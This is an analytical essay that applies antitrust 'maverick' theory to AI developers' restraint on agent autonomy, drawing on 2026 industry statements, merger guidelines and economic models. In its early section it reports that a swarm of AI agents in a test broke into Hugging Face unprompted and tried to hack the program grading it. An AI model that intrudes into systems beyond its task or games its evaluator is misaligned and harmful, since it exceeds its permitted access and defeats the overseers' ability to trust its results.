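# Maverick firms and risk-tolerant entrants as breakers of industry restraint on AI autonomy

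## Restraint on AI autonomy and the firms that can break it

In antitrust law, a maverick is a firm that disrupts its market and limits how far its rivals can coordinate. The usual example is an airline or phone company that keeps cutting prices when the others would rather raise them. Merger authorities take an interest when a larger rival tries to buy such a firm. The idea also applies to AI developers. During 2026, the heads of several large AI companies publicly supported slowing down, partly because AI systems that act without close human supervision had begun to cause trouble. A developer that declines to hold back can make restraint expensive for the others.

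### Agents and autonomy

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside software, called an agent framework, that lets it act. The framework gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It carries out each action the model chooses, feeds back the result, and repeats until the model finishes or a person steps in.

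Autonomy is how much an AI system does by itself, with its own tools and permissions, before a person approves or checks its work. A coding assistant that proposes one edit and waits has much less autonomy than an agent that works overnight on a company's servers with the password to the main database. The same model may run both, so autonomy depends partly on what the model can do and partly on what people allow it to do. What models can do has been growing quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that the length of tasks its models reliably complete alone was doubling roughly every four months (cited in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

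The incident that most changed the mood came in the summer of 2026. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the program grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), conceded that the damage was minimal but feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could build a network of hijacked computers across the whole internet.

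### What a developer can hold back

Restraint here means limiting the development, release or permissions of autonomous AI to less than what a developer could profitably ship now. A company that postpones a product because it doesn't work yet is therefore not showing restraint.

A developer can hold back before a model exists by postponing pretraining, the initial stage of training. Once it has a model, it can keep it from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. By Goldstein's account, that model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people had thought highly secure. A developer can also limit a model's use inside the company. This is a substantial sacrifice, since by April 2026 AI models were writing 80% of Anthropic's code, including some used to build the next model.

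Other forms of restraint are built into the product. With an approval step, the agent asks a person before it deletes files, spends money or sends a message. With limited permissions, it may read a mailbox but not send from it, or may work only in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. These measures are easy to add and remove. A user who is tired of clicking "allow" will notice at once that a competing agent never asks, whereas customers can't see a delayed training run and won't miss the resulting model for months. A newcomer would therefore probably weaken approval steps and permission limits sooner than it weakens restraint in training.

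### Restraint alone, in step and by agreement

A firm may hold back on its own, in response to its rivals, or because it promised them it would, and the difference matters in law and in practice.

A firm acting alone is generally free to build and sell less than it could, but it bears the whole commercial cost of waiting and can change its mind at any time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, centres its case on the intense competitive pressure each company faces not to slow down unilaterally.

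In tacit coordination, rivals soften competition by watching and responding to one another, without an agreement. For example, a developer might keep an approval step in its agent for as long as it sees its main competitor doing the same. American antitrust law does not generally treat such parallel conduct as an offence in itself. But the arrangement depends on developers being able to see what their rivals are doing, and while they can easily watch each other's products, they can hardly see each other's unreleased models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) formally model two rival firms and find, partly for this reason, that mutual slowing is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden.

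An express agreement can have terms, deadlines and inspectors, but it also carries the most legal risk, since agreements among competitors to limit what they make are antitrust law's central concern. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Agreements fail when members cheat or an important party never joins. Anthropic's June report argued that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. But training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, the report said, and a developer that quietly continued could take the lead. Goldstein thinks China, which the report left out of its analysis, is the larger obstacle.

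### The restraint that existed in late 2026

Most of the public activity went under the name of "pacing the frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the employees' statement appeared on July 28 with 1,324 signatures. The count later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but none of them promised to use those tools.

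Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have; AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access but left the limits on progress to industry-wide coordination. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, responded favourably, and Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters. Karpf was wary, pointing out that Amodei ran the company that was winning the race and was preparing to go public.

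The nearest thing to a joint commitment came on September 29, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment
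- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, though President Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino describes no limits on how fast companies may develop models or how much independence they may give them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life, including a new personal assistant. Presenting these products didn't contradict the accord, which calls for checks on powerful agents but leaves companies free to sell them.

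In November Pachocki suggested a more binding approach, in which developers would commit not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits, which remained a proposal, would rest partly on perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought the idea was good but weaker than some alternatives, partly because a developer could game the measure.

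Then, on November 30, Anthropic announced restraint of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", outlined a law to slow the frontier, and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily and unilaterally. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists the other steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests. It held one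 frontier model back from full internal use pending more tests. It also would not use a new frontier model for research on improving capabilities in the first 14 days after training it.

It is unclear whether this pause counts as restraint in the sense defined above. One commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic may simply have finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. Another commenter replied that a sham announced so publicly would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. There is also some evidence that Anthropic made a real sacrifice. It moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in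 its internal systems (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

### How much the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland suspects this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic itself expected its smaller-scale work to make up some, though far from all, of the lost time.

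Both assessments can be right, because six weeks is a large part of a lead over rivals but a small part of the time until dangerous AI. If the model is anywhere near correct, Anthropic sacrificed weeks of its competitive position to give the world a few extra days, plus any benefit from the additional security and alignment work. That is a poor tradeoff for a firm acting alone, and it would improve if the others slowed down as well.

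The 14-day wait does better. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Their agreement with Lifland is weaker support than it looks, because they ran the AI Futures Project's own model.

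Anthropic volunteered, as an experiment, to wait 14 days with each generation of models while its competitors remained free to continue. It would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if its competitors had to wait too, and Amodei wants a law that would impose this on every frontier developer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks him for not adopting the longer wait alone, since 14 days for each of six more generations adds up to only 84 days.

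### Speed, autonomy and the thin joint part

Very little of this restraint concerns autonomy directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level get developed, and that describes most of what happened in 2026. The delay in pretraining is about speed, and the pause on general release is about people misusing models. The 14-day wait comes closest to autonomy, because Amodei meant it as a first step towards preventing AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The accord also touches on autonomy by asking companies to make sure their models do not hack into other systems. But none of these measures requires a company to keep an approval step in a product or to cap the permissions a customer may grant. Slower progress does restrain autonomy indirectly,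 since less capable models can't work alone for as long.

Joint restraint is even more limited, consisting of one voluntary accord on controls and audits, a promise to hold meetings, and considerable public support for proposals that nobody had put into effect by early December. Developers may also be practicing tacit restraint, limiting their agents' autonomy because they see competitors doing the same. This is hard to tell from outside because each developer also has its own reasons for restraint, such as avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment, and would act in much the same way regardless of what its competitors did.

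In a market where rivals already coordinate, a maverick disrupts that coordination. Among AI developers, a maverick would mostly make restraint harder to sustain for firms that have chosen it individually, or keep joint restraint from forming.

### Who might break it

The incumbents are established developers with large revenue, many users and a reputation to protect. There are four main candidates for the maverick's role.

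Startups have little to lose and need a way to stand out. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developers cannot take it back. Hobbyists build and run agent frameworks on their own machines and can grant an agent every permission they have. They fit the definition only loosely, since many of them aren't firms. Firms under lenient rules train or deploy their systems where the law requires less of them. These categories overlap, and a startup that publishes its weights and operates in a lenient country belongs to three of them.

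A firm's category doesn't determine how it behaves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs another startup, Safe Superintelligence, both signed the July statement. OpenAI, an incumbent, signed the accord and launched its more independent assistant on the same day. None of the accord's six signatories is a Chinese developer, and Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

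## The maverick in merger law

American merger law tries to prevent tacit coordination, which the rest of antitrust law can barely reach. If rival airlines agree on fares, prosecutors can charge them under the Sherman Act, but tacit coordination often leaves no agreement to prosecute. The Clayton Act lets the government act earlier, by blocking a merger whose effect may be substantially to lessen competition. A merger can do this by making it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate, which lawyers call its coordinated effects. Buying a maverick is the obvious example. The buyer gets the maverick's customers and equipment, and every large firm in the market no longer faces a rival that wouldn't coordinate.

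### From the 1992 guidelines to the 2023 guidelines

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the job of reviewing mergers and publish guidelines on how they do it. The guidelines aren't binding law, though courts have looked to them. The 1992 version defined a maverick as a firm with a greater economic incentive than most of its rivals to depart from the terms on which they coordinated. According to *The Maverick Theory* (2014), a comment in the *Saint Louis University Law Journal*, the agencies at first treated maverick status as one of many pieces of evidence about whether the firms left after a merger could coordinate.

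The 2010 guidelines gave mavericks more weight by treating the loss of one as direct evidence that a merger was anticompetitive. They defined a maverick as a firm that disrupts its market "to the benefit of customers" and gave four examples. A maverick might threaten to disrupt the market with a new technology or business model, have an incentive to lead price cuts, be able and willing to expand production quickly from spare capacity, or have often resisted industry norms on prices and other terms.

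In the current merger guidelines, from December 2023, the Department of Justice's *Guideline 3* lists three primary signs that a merger raises the risk of coordination: a highly concentrated market, past coordination or attempts at it, and the elimination of a maverick. Any one of them is enough for the agencies to conclude that the risk has materially increased. The guidelines now define a maverick simply as "a firm with a disruptive presence in a market", but a maverick reduces the risk only while it keeps the incentives that make it disruptive. A merger that changes those incentives can therefore cause concern even if the maverick's brand and staff survive. For example, a discount airline that acquires a large stake in expensive routes may no longer want to undercut its rivals.

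In their July 2023 draft, the agencies proposed a stronger rule, under which evidence that a merger would eliminate a maverick created a presumption of coordination. The final text dropped this presumption and kept one only for highly concentrated markets, according to the law firm Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ* (2023). For mavericks, the agencies "may conclude" that the risk is higher, but they don't have to.

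The 2023 wording fits AI developers better than the older versions did. It covers coordination on any dimension of competition, including product features, so a developer that drops an approval step its rivals have tacitly kept could count as a maverick. The definition also no longer includes the phrase "to the benefit of customers", so a firm can qualify without evidence that its disruption benefits them. However, the guidelines treat coordination among rivals as a loss of competition and make no separate provision for coordination that prevents accidents.

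These guidelines still appear to be in force. In February 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, both told their staffs to keep using them. The law firm Vedder Price found this somewhat surprising, since an all-Democrat commission and the Biden Justice Department had adopted them. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for practitioners, still describes the 2023 text.

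In February 2026, the two agencies asked for views on separate guidance about collaboration between competitors, which would replace guidance withdrawn at the end of the previous administration, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). That guidance would matter more to developers who want to agree on restraint than to one that wants to buy a rival. The European Commission is revising its merger guidelines too. It published a draft on April 30, described in Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026), and Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the final version is expected at the end of the year.

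### Baker's argument for building the analysis around the maverick

For decades courts presumed that a merger was harmful if it left a market highly concentrated. By the turn of the century that presumption was weakening, partly because economists no longer agreed on why fewer firms should mean more coordination. Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, proposed rebuilding the analysis around the maverick, the firm that keeps coordinated prices from going higher. He starts from the premise that coordination is often incomplete, meaning that firms keep prices above the competitive level but below what they would charge if they acted as one.

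Suppose four airlines fly the same route. Three would like to charge $300, but the fourth does best at $240 and won't follow the others above that. Fares settle near $240, because anyone charging much more loses too many passengers. A merger between any two of the airlines would leave three, but its effect on fares depends on which two merge. If two of the airlines that want to charge $300 merge, the fourth still holds fares near $240. If one of them buys the fourth, fares can climb towards $300.

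Baker's approach can therefore support clearing a merger as well as condemning one. It also gives the old presumption a new justification when nobody can tell which firm is the maverick or how a merger would change its incentives. With fewer firms left, it is less likely that any will behave as a maverick.

Baker offered three ways to find the maverick, which Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020), in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior*, summarise:

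- **Observed conduct.** Investigators look for the firm that starts price cuts or refuses to follow price increases.
- **Response to shocks.** When something outside the industry's control raises or lowers one firm's costs, prices across the market should move much more if that firm is the maverick.
- **Underlying traits.** Investigators look for reasons a firm would gain less from coordination, such as unusually low costs, spare capacity, an ability to expand output secretly, or a high discount rate, meaning that it cares less than its rivals about future profits.

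The Justice Department relied on Modelo's conduct when it challenged Anheuser-Busch InBev's 2012 plan to buy the half of the Mexican brewer that it didn't already own. Modelo had only about 7% of the American beer market. But the department alleged that when the two largest brewers raised prices, Modelo held its own steady and gained market share, mainly with Corona. Anheuser-Busch InBev complained in internal documents about the pressure this created.

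In 2004, by contrast, the FTC failed to stop Arch Coal from buying Triton Coal. The agency argued that Triton had rapidly expanded production at a Wyoming mine while other producers held back. The court found that the mine was among the most expensive in the region to run, that Triton neither led nor influenced prices, and that its conduct at one mine wasn't enough to make it a maverick.

Conduct would be the easiest test to apply to AI developers, since anyone can see which company first sells an agent that acts without asking for approval. A test based on shocks would need an event that held back only one developer, such as a chip shortage, and evidence of whether its rivals then became more cautious. Traits are easy to list but prove little on their own. Every industry has a lowest-cost firm, as Kwoka and colleagues point out, but many have no recognised maverick.

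### Four mergers and what happened afterwards

In October 2010 the tax preparer H&R Block agreed to buy the company behind TaxACT, a cheap program for people who file their own taxes, for $287.5 million. The Justice Department sued the following May. TaxACT had introduced free federal filing and consistently undercut its two larger rivals, H&R Block and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. In its complaint, the department predicted that removing "this maverick" would leave a virtual duopoly that could coordinate prices more successfully.

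The government won in the autumn of 2011. The three companies served about 90% of the market, according to Cravath, and the court concluded that a merger of the second and third largest would end direct competition between them and make coordination more likely. But the judge wrote that calling a firm a maverick was little more than "a game of semantic gotcha" unless the government could identify firms whose independence was truly essential to competition. H&R Block dropped the deal. InfoSpace, an internet company from outside the tax business, bought TaxACT early in 2012, so TaxACT stayed independent of both larger rivals.

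In 2011 AT&T, then the second-largest American wireless carrier, tried to buy T-Mobile, the fourth-largest. The Justice Department sued, partly because it expected the merger to end T-Mobile's disruptive behaviour, and AT&T gave up that December.

T-Mobile then did well. It merged with the prepaid carrier MetroPCS in 2013, and Fortune (2017) reported that its share price had more than quadrupled in the four years since, while AT&T's rose 5% and Verizon's fell 15%. Share prices don't show whether customers gained, but the American Antitrust Institute (2018), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, argues that they did and that the Justice Department had predicted it. The case is good evidence that a protected maverick can keep disrupting its market, but weaker evidence that protection alone was enough, because AT&T had to give T-Mobile valuable spectrum as compensation when the deal collapsed.

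The maverick was the buyer when T-Mobile proposed to acquire Sprint, the other aggressive carrier, and reduce the number of national networks from four to three. Dua and Waehrer describe the Justice Department's complaint as unequivocal that this would reduce competition and harm customers, but the department settled. Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost Mobile, went to the satellite television company Dish, which was to build a fourth national network and take over the maverick's role. A group of states sued separately and lost in February 2020, when the judge accepted that Dish would compete as a disruptive maverick. Kwoka and colleagues object that the department never explained how the role would pass to Dish.

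The maverick role didn't pass successfully to Dish. In August 2025 its parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell a large part of its spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to rely on AT&T as Boost's main network partner. It is harder to settle whether T-Mobile itself remained a maverick. The magazine Regulation (2024) recounts critics' warnings that the merger would turn T-Mobile into a sleepy incumbent cooperating with Verizon and AT&T. Defenders of the deal point to how well the wireless market has done since. A commentary in CircleID (2024) replies that nearly all of those improvements would probably have come without the merger, as technology advanced and the market matured. Neither side can observe how the market would have developed if Sprint had stayed independent.

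Spirit Airlines sold seats at very low fares and charged extra for almost everything else. JetBlue agreed in 2022 to buy it for $3.8 billion. The Justice Department sued in March 2023, alleging that travellers would lose Spirit's fares and the pressure those fares put on other airlines. A federal judge blocked the deal in January 2024.

Spirit went bankrupt twice and stopped flying in early May 2026. Days later its lawyer apologised in court to Americans "who may now be priced entirely out" of air travel, according to The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle* (2026). Brownell (2026), in *Joe Biden And Donald Trump Crushed Spirit Airlines In Rare Bipartisan Effort*, partly blames the government, since the merger with JetBlue might have saved the airline. That is possible, though JetBlue was also losing money.

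Other explanations for Spirit's collapse include the jump in fuel prices caused by the war in Iran. Lawyers writing in Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* fault the airline for treating its first bankruptcy almost as business as usual and not using the strongest legal tools for restructuring. Reason's *How both Biden and Trump helped kill Spirit Airlines* (2026) criticises both administrations but holds no single factor wholly responsible.

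Even a successful merger would have removed Spirit as an independent discounter, so travellers were likely to lose the maverick either way. Blocking the merger kept Spirit flying for about two more years, though allowing it might have kept more of the airline's planes and staff in use, at higher fares.

The economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) uses the term "anti-mavericks" for merger targets that are losing competitive force, so that their current market share overstates how much they will constrain rivals in future. American law has a failing-firm defence, but the target must face a grave probability of failure, have little or no prospect of reorganising, and have no other available buyer. A maverick can be too healthy to qualify and still be a few years from closing. The same could be true of an AI startup that gives away a daring product while it spends its investors' money.

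### How often a maverick decides a case

Kwoka and colleagues cite Coate's count of the mergers that the FTC challenged on grounds of coordinated effects between 1993 and 2003. In nearly 20% of them, the agency alleged that one of the merging firms was a maverick. It usually did so to support its main argument, and few cases focused on whether the firm was a maverick.

The European figures are lower. *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions* (Bromfield and Olczak, 2018) reviewed 274 merger investigations since 2000 and found references to a maverick in only 22, or 8%. The Commission established that there was a maverick in five cases, less than 2% of all the investigations. The American and European percentages aren't directly comparable, because Coate counted only mergers the agency had already decided to fight on a theory in which mavericks are relevant,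 while the European review covers investigations much more broadly.

The five European cases also fit the theory poorly. All came after the EU added mavericks to its merger guidelines in 2004, and most concerned unilateral effects, meaning a merged firm's ability to raise prices on its own. Bromfield and Olczak suggest that the maverick concept can make sense in such cases if firms reposition their products after a merger. Still, the Commission has mostly used it to protect unusually strong competitors, and seldom to protect firms that were breaking up tacit coordination, which is the only use relevant to AI restraint.

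Enforcement has also been inconsistent. In 2013 the Justice Department challenged the merger of American Airlines and US Airways, partly to preserve US Airways' practice of undercutting rivals' nonstop flights with cheap connecting ones. It later withdrew its opposition. A few years earlier it had let Southwest buy AirTran without expressing concern, though both were low-cost mavericks.

### Fruits's case for dropping the concept

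The economist Eric Fruits takes this record to suggest that the concept is empty. In *Merger Lore*, his original attack on it in Truth on the Market, he jokes that there is always a reason to block a merger, because it creates a monopoly if the firm is big and eliminates a maverick if the firm is small.

*Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (Fruits 2020) sets out his more serious objection, which is a dilemma. If all firms in a market have the same costs and face the same demand, each gains by undercutting the others, so every firm has a reason to be the maverick and the term doesn't distinguish any of them. If instead one firm has special costs or a taste for aggressive behaviour, the economist has built the maverick into the model and learns nothing from finding it there.

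Fruits applies this to a laboratory experiment by Darai, Roux and Schneider. Four people each ran a firm with no production costs and chose a price between 0 and 100 each round. A computerised buyer bought 300 units from whoever charged least and split the order if there was a tie. After each block of ten rounds except the last, the players could offer to merge and share profits. Players who charged low prices received more merger offers and were more reluctant to accept them. The researchers concluded that firms may use mergers to get rid of mavericks when collusion has failed.

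Fruits thinks the low bidders could just as well have been winners who saw no reason to share their profits, or beginners who hadn't understood the game. About 80% of the games ended in monopoly, so most of the supposed mavericks eventually sold out. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, which records what the low bidders did but can't establish why. It applies less to the 2023 guidelines, which already assume that a maverick may stop being one.

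Others have reached similar conclusions about the theory but do not want to abandon it. Owings (2013), in *Identifying a Maverick*, argues that no legal authority has persuasively defined a maverick, and Bromfield (2016), in *Maverick firms and merger policy*, found neither a formal theory of mavericks nor an established method of identifying them.

Kwoka and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a policy "is not much of a policy at all" if a merger may preserve, extinguish or create a maverick and there is no way to predict which. They therefore use a model to explain why firms behave as mavericks. In it, a small firm with low costs and limited capacity earns more by selling everything it can than by cooperating with its larger rival, but once it grows large enough, it earns more by cooperating.

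That answers part of Fruits's dilemma. The model assumes that one firm differs from the other, but that firm's aggression follows from its costs and capacity, which an investigator can try to measure. His objection would still apply to a maverick defined only by its boldness. Likewise, to usefully call an AI developer a maverick, one would have to identify what it gains by moving ahead while others hold back, and what would make it stop.

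## Why a firm breaks with its rivals, and when it stops

Every firm that coordinates with its rivals gives something up. An airline that keeps its fares high sells fewer seats than it could, and accepts this because its rivals' high fares let it charge more for each seat. A firm has reason to break away when it gives up more than it gains from its rivals' restraint.

### When coordination pays

Loertscher and Marx (2021), in *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, use this comparison to define a maverick precisely. They study suppliers who divide up a market by having only one of them bid each time a buyer asks for bids. This is worthwhile for a supplier only if it is the chosen bidder more than a certain fraction of the time, called its critical share. In an example from Loertscher and Marx (2020), *Incomplete Information and IO*, a firm earns 10 if everyone competes and 30 if it is the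 chosen bidder, so its critical share is one third. Coordination can work only if the firms' critical shares add up to less than 100%.

A maverick is a firm outside the coordinating group whose presence raises the group's total critical share from below 100% to 100% or more. Suppose three suppliers take turns being chosen, and each would earn 10 by competing and 40 when chosen. Each must be chosen 25% of the time to match what it would earn by competing, so their critical shares total 75% and all three can gain by coordinating. If a fourth supplier then bids against whichever of them is chosen, the three earn 8 by competing and only 20 when chosen. Their critical shares rise to 40% each, or 120% in total, and no way of taking turns satisfies all three.

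A firm can be aggressive without meeting this definition. Its rivals may be able to coordinate despite it, or they may be unable to coordinate even if it disappears. Loertscher and Marx give the French audit industry in 2006 as an example of the first case. The four largest firms had critical shares of 9% to 13% each, about 43% in total, even with the fifth-largest firm, Mazars, competing against them, so Mazars was not a maverick. By the same test, a startup with a reckless agent isn't a maverick if the large AI developers would hold back despite it, or if they would race each other even without it.

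Kwoka and colleagues object that this bidding arrangement is a special case and that its probabilities are hard to measure. The definition also explains why the other firms give up on coordination, but not why the maverick doesn't coordinate with them, a question Kwoka and colleagues address in their own model.

### A small entrant and a large incumbent

One large incumbent and one small entrant sell identical products. At a price of p, customers buy 1 − p units in total. Each unit costs the incumbent c to make and costs the entrant nothing, but the entrant can make only K units.

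If the entrant defies the incumbent, it sells all K units. The incumbent then chooses the price that earns it the most from the remaining customers, which is (1 − K + c)/2. The entrant charges the same price, since a lower price would not let it sell more. Its profit is K(1 − K + c)/2.

If the two cooperate, they set the higher price of (1 + c)/2. The entrant still sells K units, the incumbent sells fewer than before, and they divide their combined profit in proportion to output. The entrant earns more from defiance than from cooperation as long as K is below 2c(1 − c)/(3c + 1).

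With c at 0.2, the cooperative price is always 0.60, and the entrant's choice looks like this:

| Entrant's capacity (K) | Price if it defies | Profit from defying | Profit from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.119 | 0.131 |

At a capacity of 0.10, cooperation would raise the price only slightly, and the entrant would have to share the large profit on its low-cost units with a rival that earns less on each sale. As the entrant grows, its own output lowers the price further, and it takes that loss on more units. It switches to cooperating at a capacity of 0.20, when it makes 40% of all sales, so it can remain a maverick long after it has stopped being small in the ordinary sense.

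The entrant's defiance lowers the price by K/2. A tiny entrant therefore has good reason to defy the incumbent but hardly disrupts the market. The disruption is greatest when the entrant is just below the size at which it would stop defying the incumbent.

An entrant can also switch from defying to cooperating without growing, if the incumbent's costs fall. When the entrant's capacity is 0.20 and the incumbent's unit cost is 0.3, the entrant earns 0.110 by defying and 0.104 by cooperating. If the incumbent cuts its unit cost to 0.1 and the entrant's capacity stays the same, the entrant earns 0.090 by defying and 0.099 by cooperating.

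Adding incumbents makes defiance less attractive unless the entrant can count on them to keep cooperating with each other. Kwoka and colleagues assume that two incumbents would compete if the entrant refused to cooperate. This would lower the price the entrant gets, so it would switch to cooperating at a capacity of 0.08 instead of 0.20. With three incumbents and the same costs, their general formula gives a threshold of zero, meaning defiance is never profitable. But if the incumbents would keep cooperating whatever the entrant did, they would act like a single firm and the threshold would return to 0.20.

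### How much depends on sharing profits

The model's result depends heavily on how the firms divide their profits. At the switching point, a cooperating entrant earns 0.12 from its own sales and gives 0.02 of that to the incumbent. If each firm kept what it earned, the entrant would prefer cooperation at every capacity, because it would sell just as many units at a higher price. The model therefore fits a cartel that shares profits better than rivals who only watch one another. Kwoka and colleagues list the division of profits as a limitation and also note that neither firm considers the future.

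Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, get a similar result without such payments. In their model all firms have the same costs, and a firm that joins a cartel has to sell less than it could. A small firm would hardly raise the price by joining but would lose sales, so it stays out, charges just under the cartel's price and sells everything it can make. A larger firm has more effect on the price and may do better inside. In vitamin B1, for example, the cartel's share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% over three years as Chinese producers outside it expanded.

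A firm can also limit coordination from the inside. *Are we there yet* (Hatzitaskos and Muhamedrahimov, 2025) describes price leadership in American beer, where Anheuser-Busch InBev announced a price increase each year and MillerCoors largely followed. The leader can raise the price only until some follower would earn more by cheating, so the firm that would cheat first sets the limit for everyone. According to *Recent Advances in Economic Methodology for Coordinated Effects* (Daubenspeck, Maxwell Koegel and colleagues, 2023), this is often a firm of moderate size. Among AI developers, it could be one that signs every joint statement. If it would wait at most two weeks before using each new model, the others can't set a longer wait without losing it.

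Not all models predict that growth ends in cooperation. In Zhao (2016), *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Free Market Entry and Firm Heterogeneity*, only moderately productive firms gain from joining a cartel, while the least and the most productive do better outside. Kwoka and colleagues' figures give slight support for this too. With c at 0.2, both firms gain from cooperation only while the entrant's capacity is in the narrow range from 0.20 to about 0.27. Above that, the incumbent gains only if the entrant compensates it.

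### Southwest Airlines

Kwoka and colleagues compare their model with the history of Southwest Airlines, but they don't test the model formally. From the 1980s, Southwest charged so much less than the established airlines that researchers named the resulting fall in fares the "Southwest effect".

Southwest's cost advantage then shrank. In 2002 it spent 7.4 cents to fly one seat one mile, nearly 30% less than the established airlines' average of 10.3 cents. The gap narrowed to 19% in 2007, and in 2012 and 2013 Southwest's costs were slightly above the average. Its advantage was 7% in 2014 and about 9% in 2019. Meanwhile, its share of domestic passengers rose from 10% in 1995 to about 20%.

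Southwest also became more cautious about adding flights, which tends to keep fares up. It cut nearly 10% of its domestic departures between 2007 and 2012, according to an MIT study that Kwoka and colleagues cite. Other low-cost airlines were adding flights in those years, so a weak economy can't fully explain the cuts. On a 2011 investor call, Southwest said it would keep its capacity flat "or slightly down" the following year. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (2021) quotes Alaska Airlines in 2014 praising the "capacity discipline" of its West Coast rivals, including Southwest. Skift's *Original Disruptor Southwest Airlines Survives on Ruthless Business Savvy* (2018) reports industry analyst Seth Kaplan's view that Southwest started as a maverick and had become very conservative.

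The most useful evidence compares Southwest's routes with one another. *From the Fringe to the Forefront* (Kwoka, Hearle and Alepin, 2016) found, in data from 2009 and 2010, that Southwest's presence lowered the established airlines' fares by 21% where it had less than a quarter of a route. Fares were a further 8.9% lower where it had between a quarter and a half, and a further 7.4% lower where it had between half and three quarters. Above that there was no extra reduction, so Southwest held fares down no more on the routes it dominated than on those where it was a minor competitor. This fits the model, because the same airline behaved less aggressively where it was larger. It isn't conclusive, since the routes an airline comes to dominate may differ in other ways, such as having too few passengers to attract much competition.

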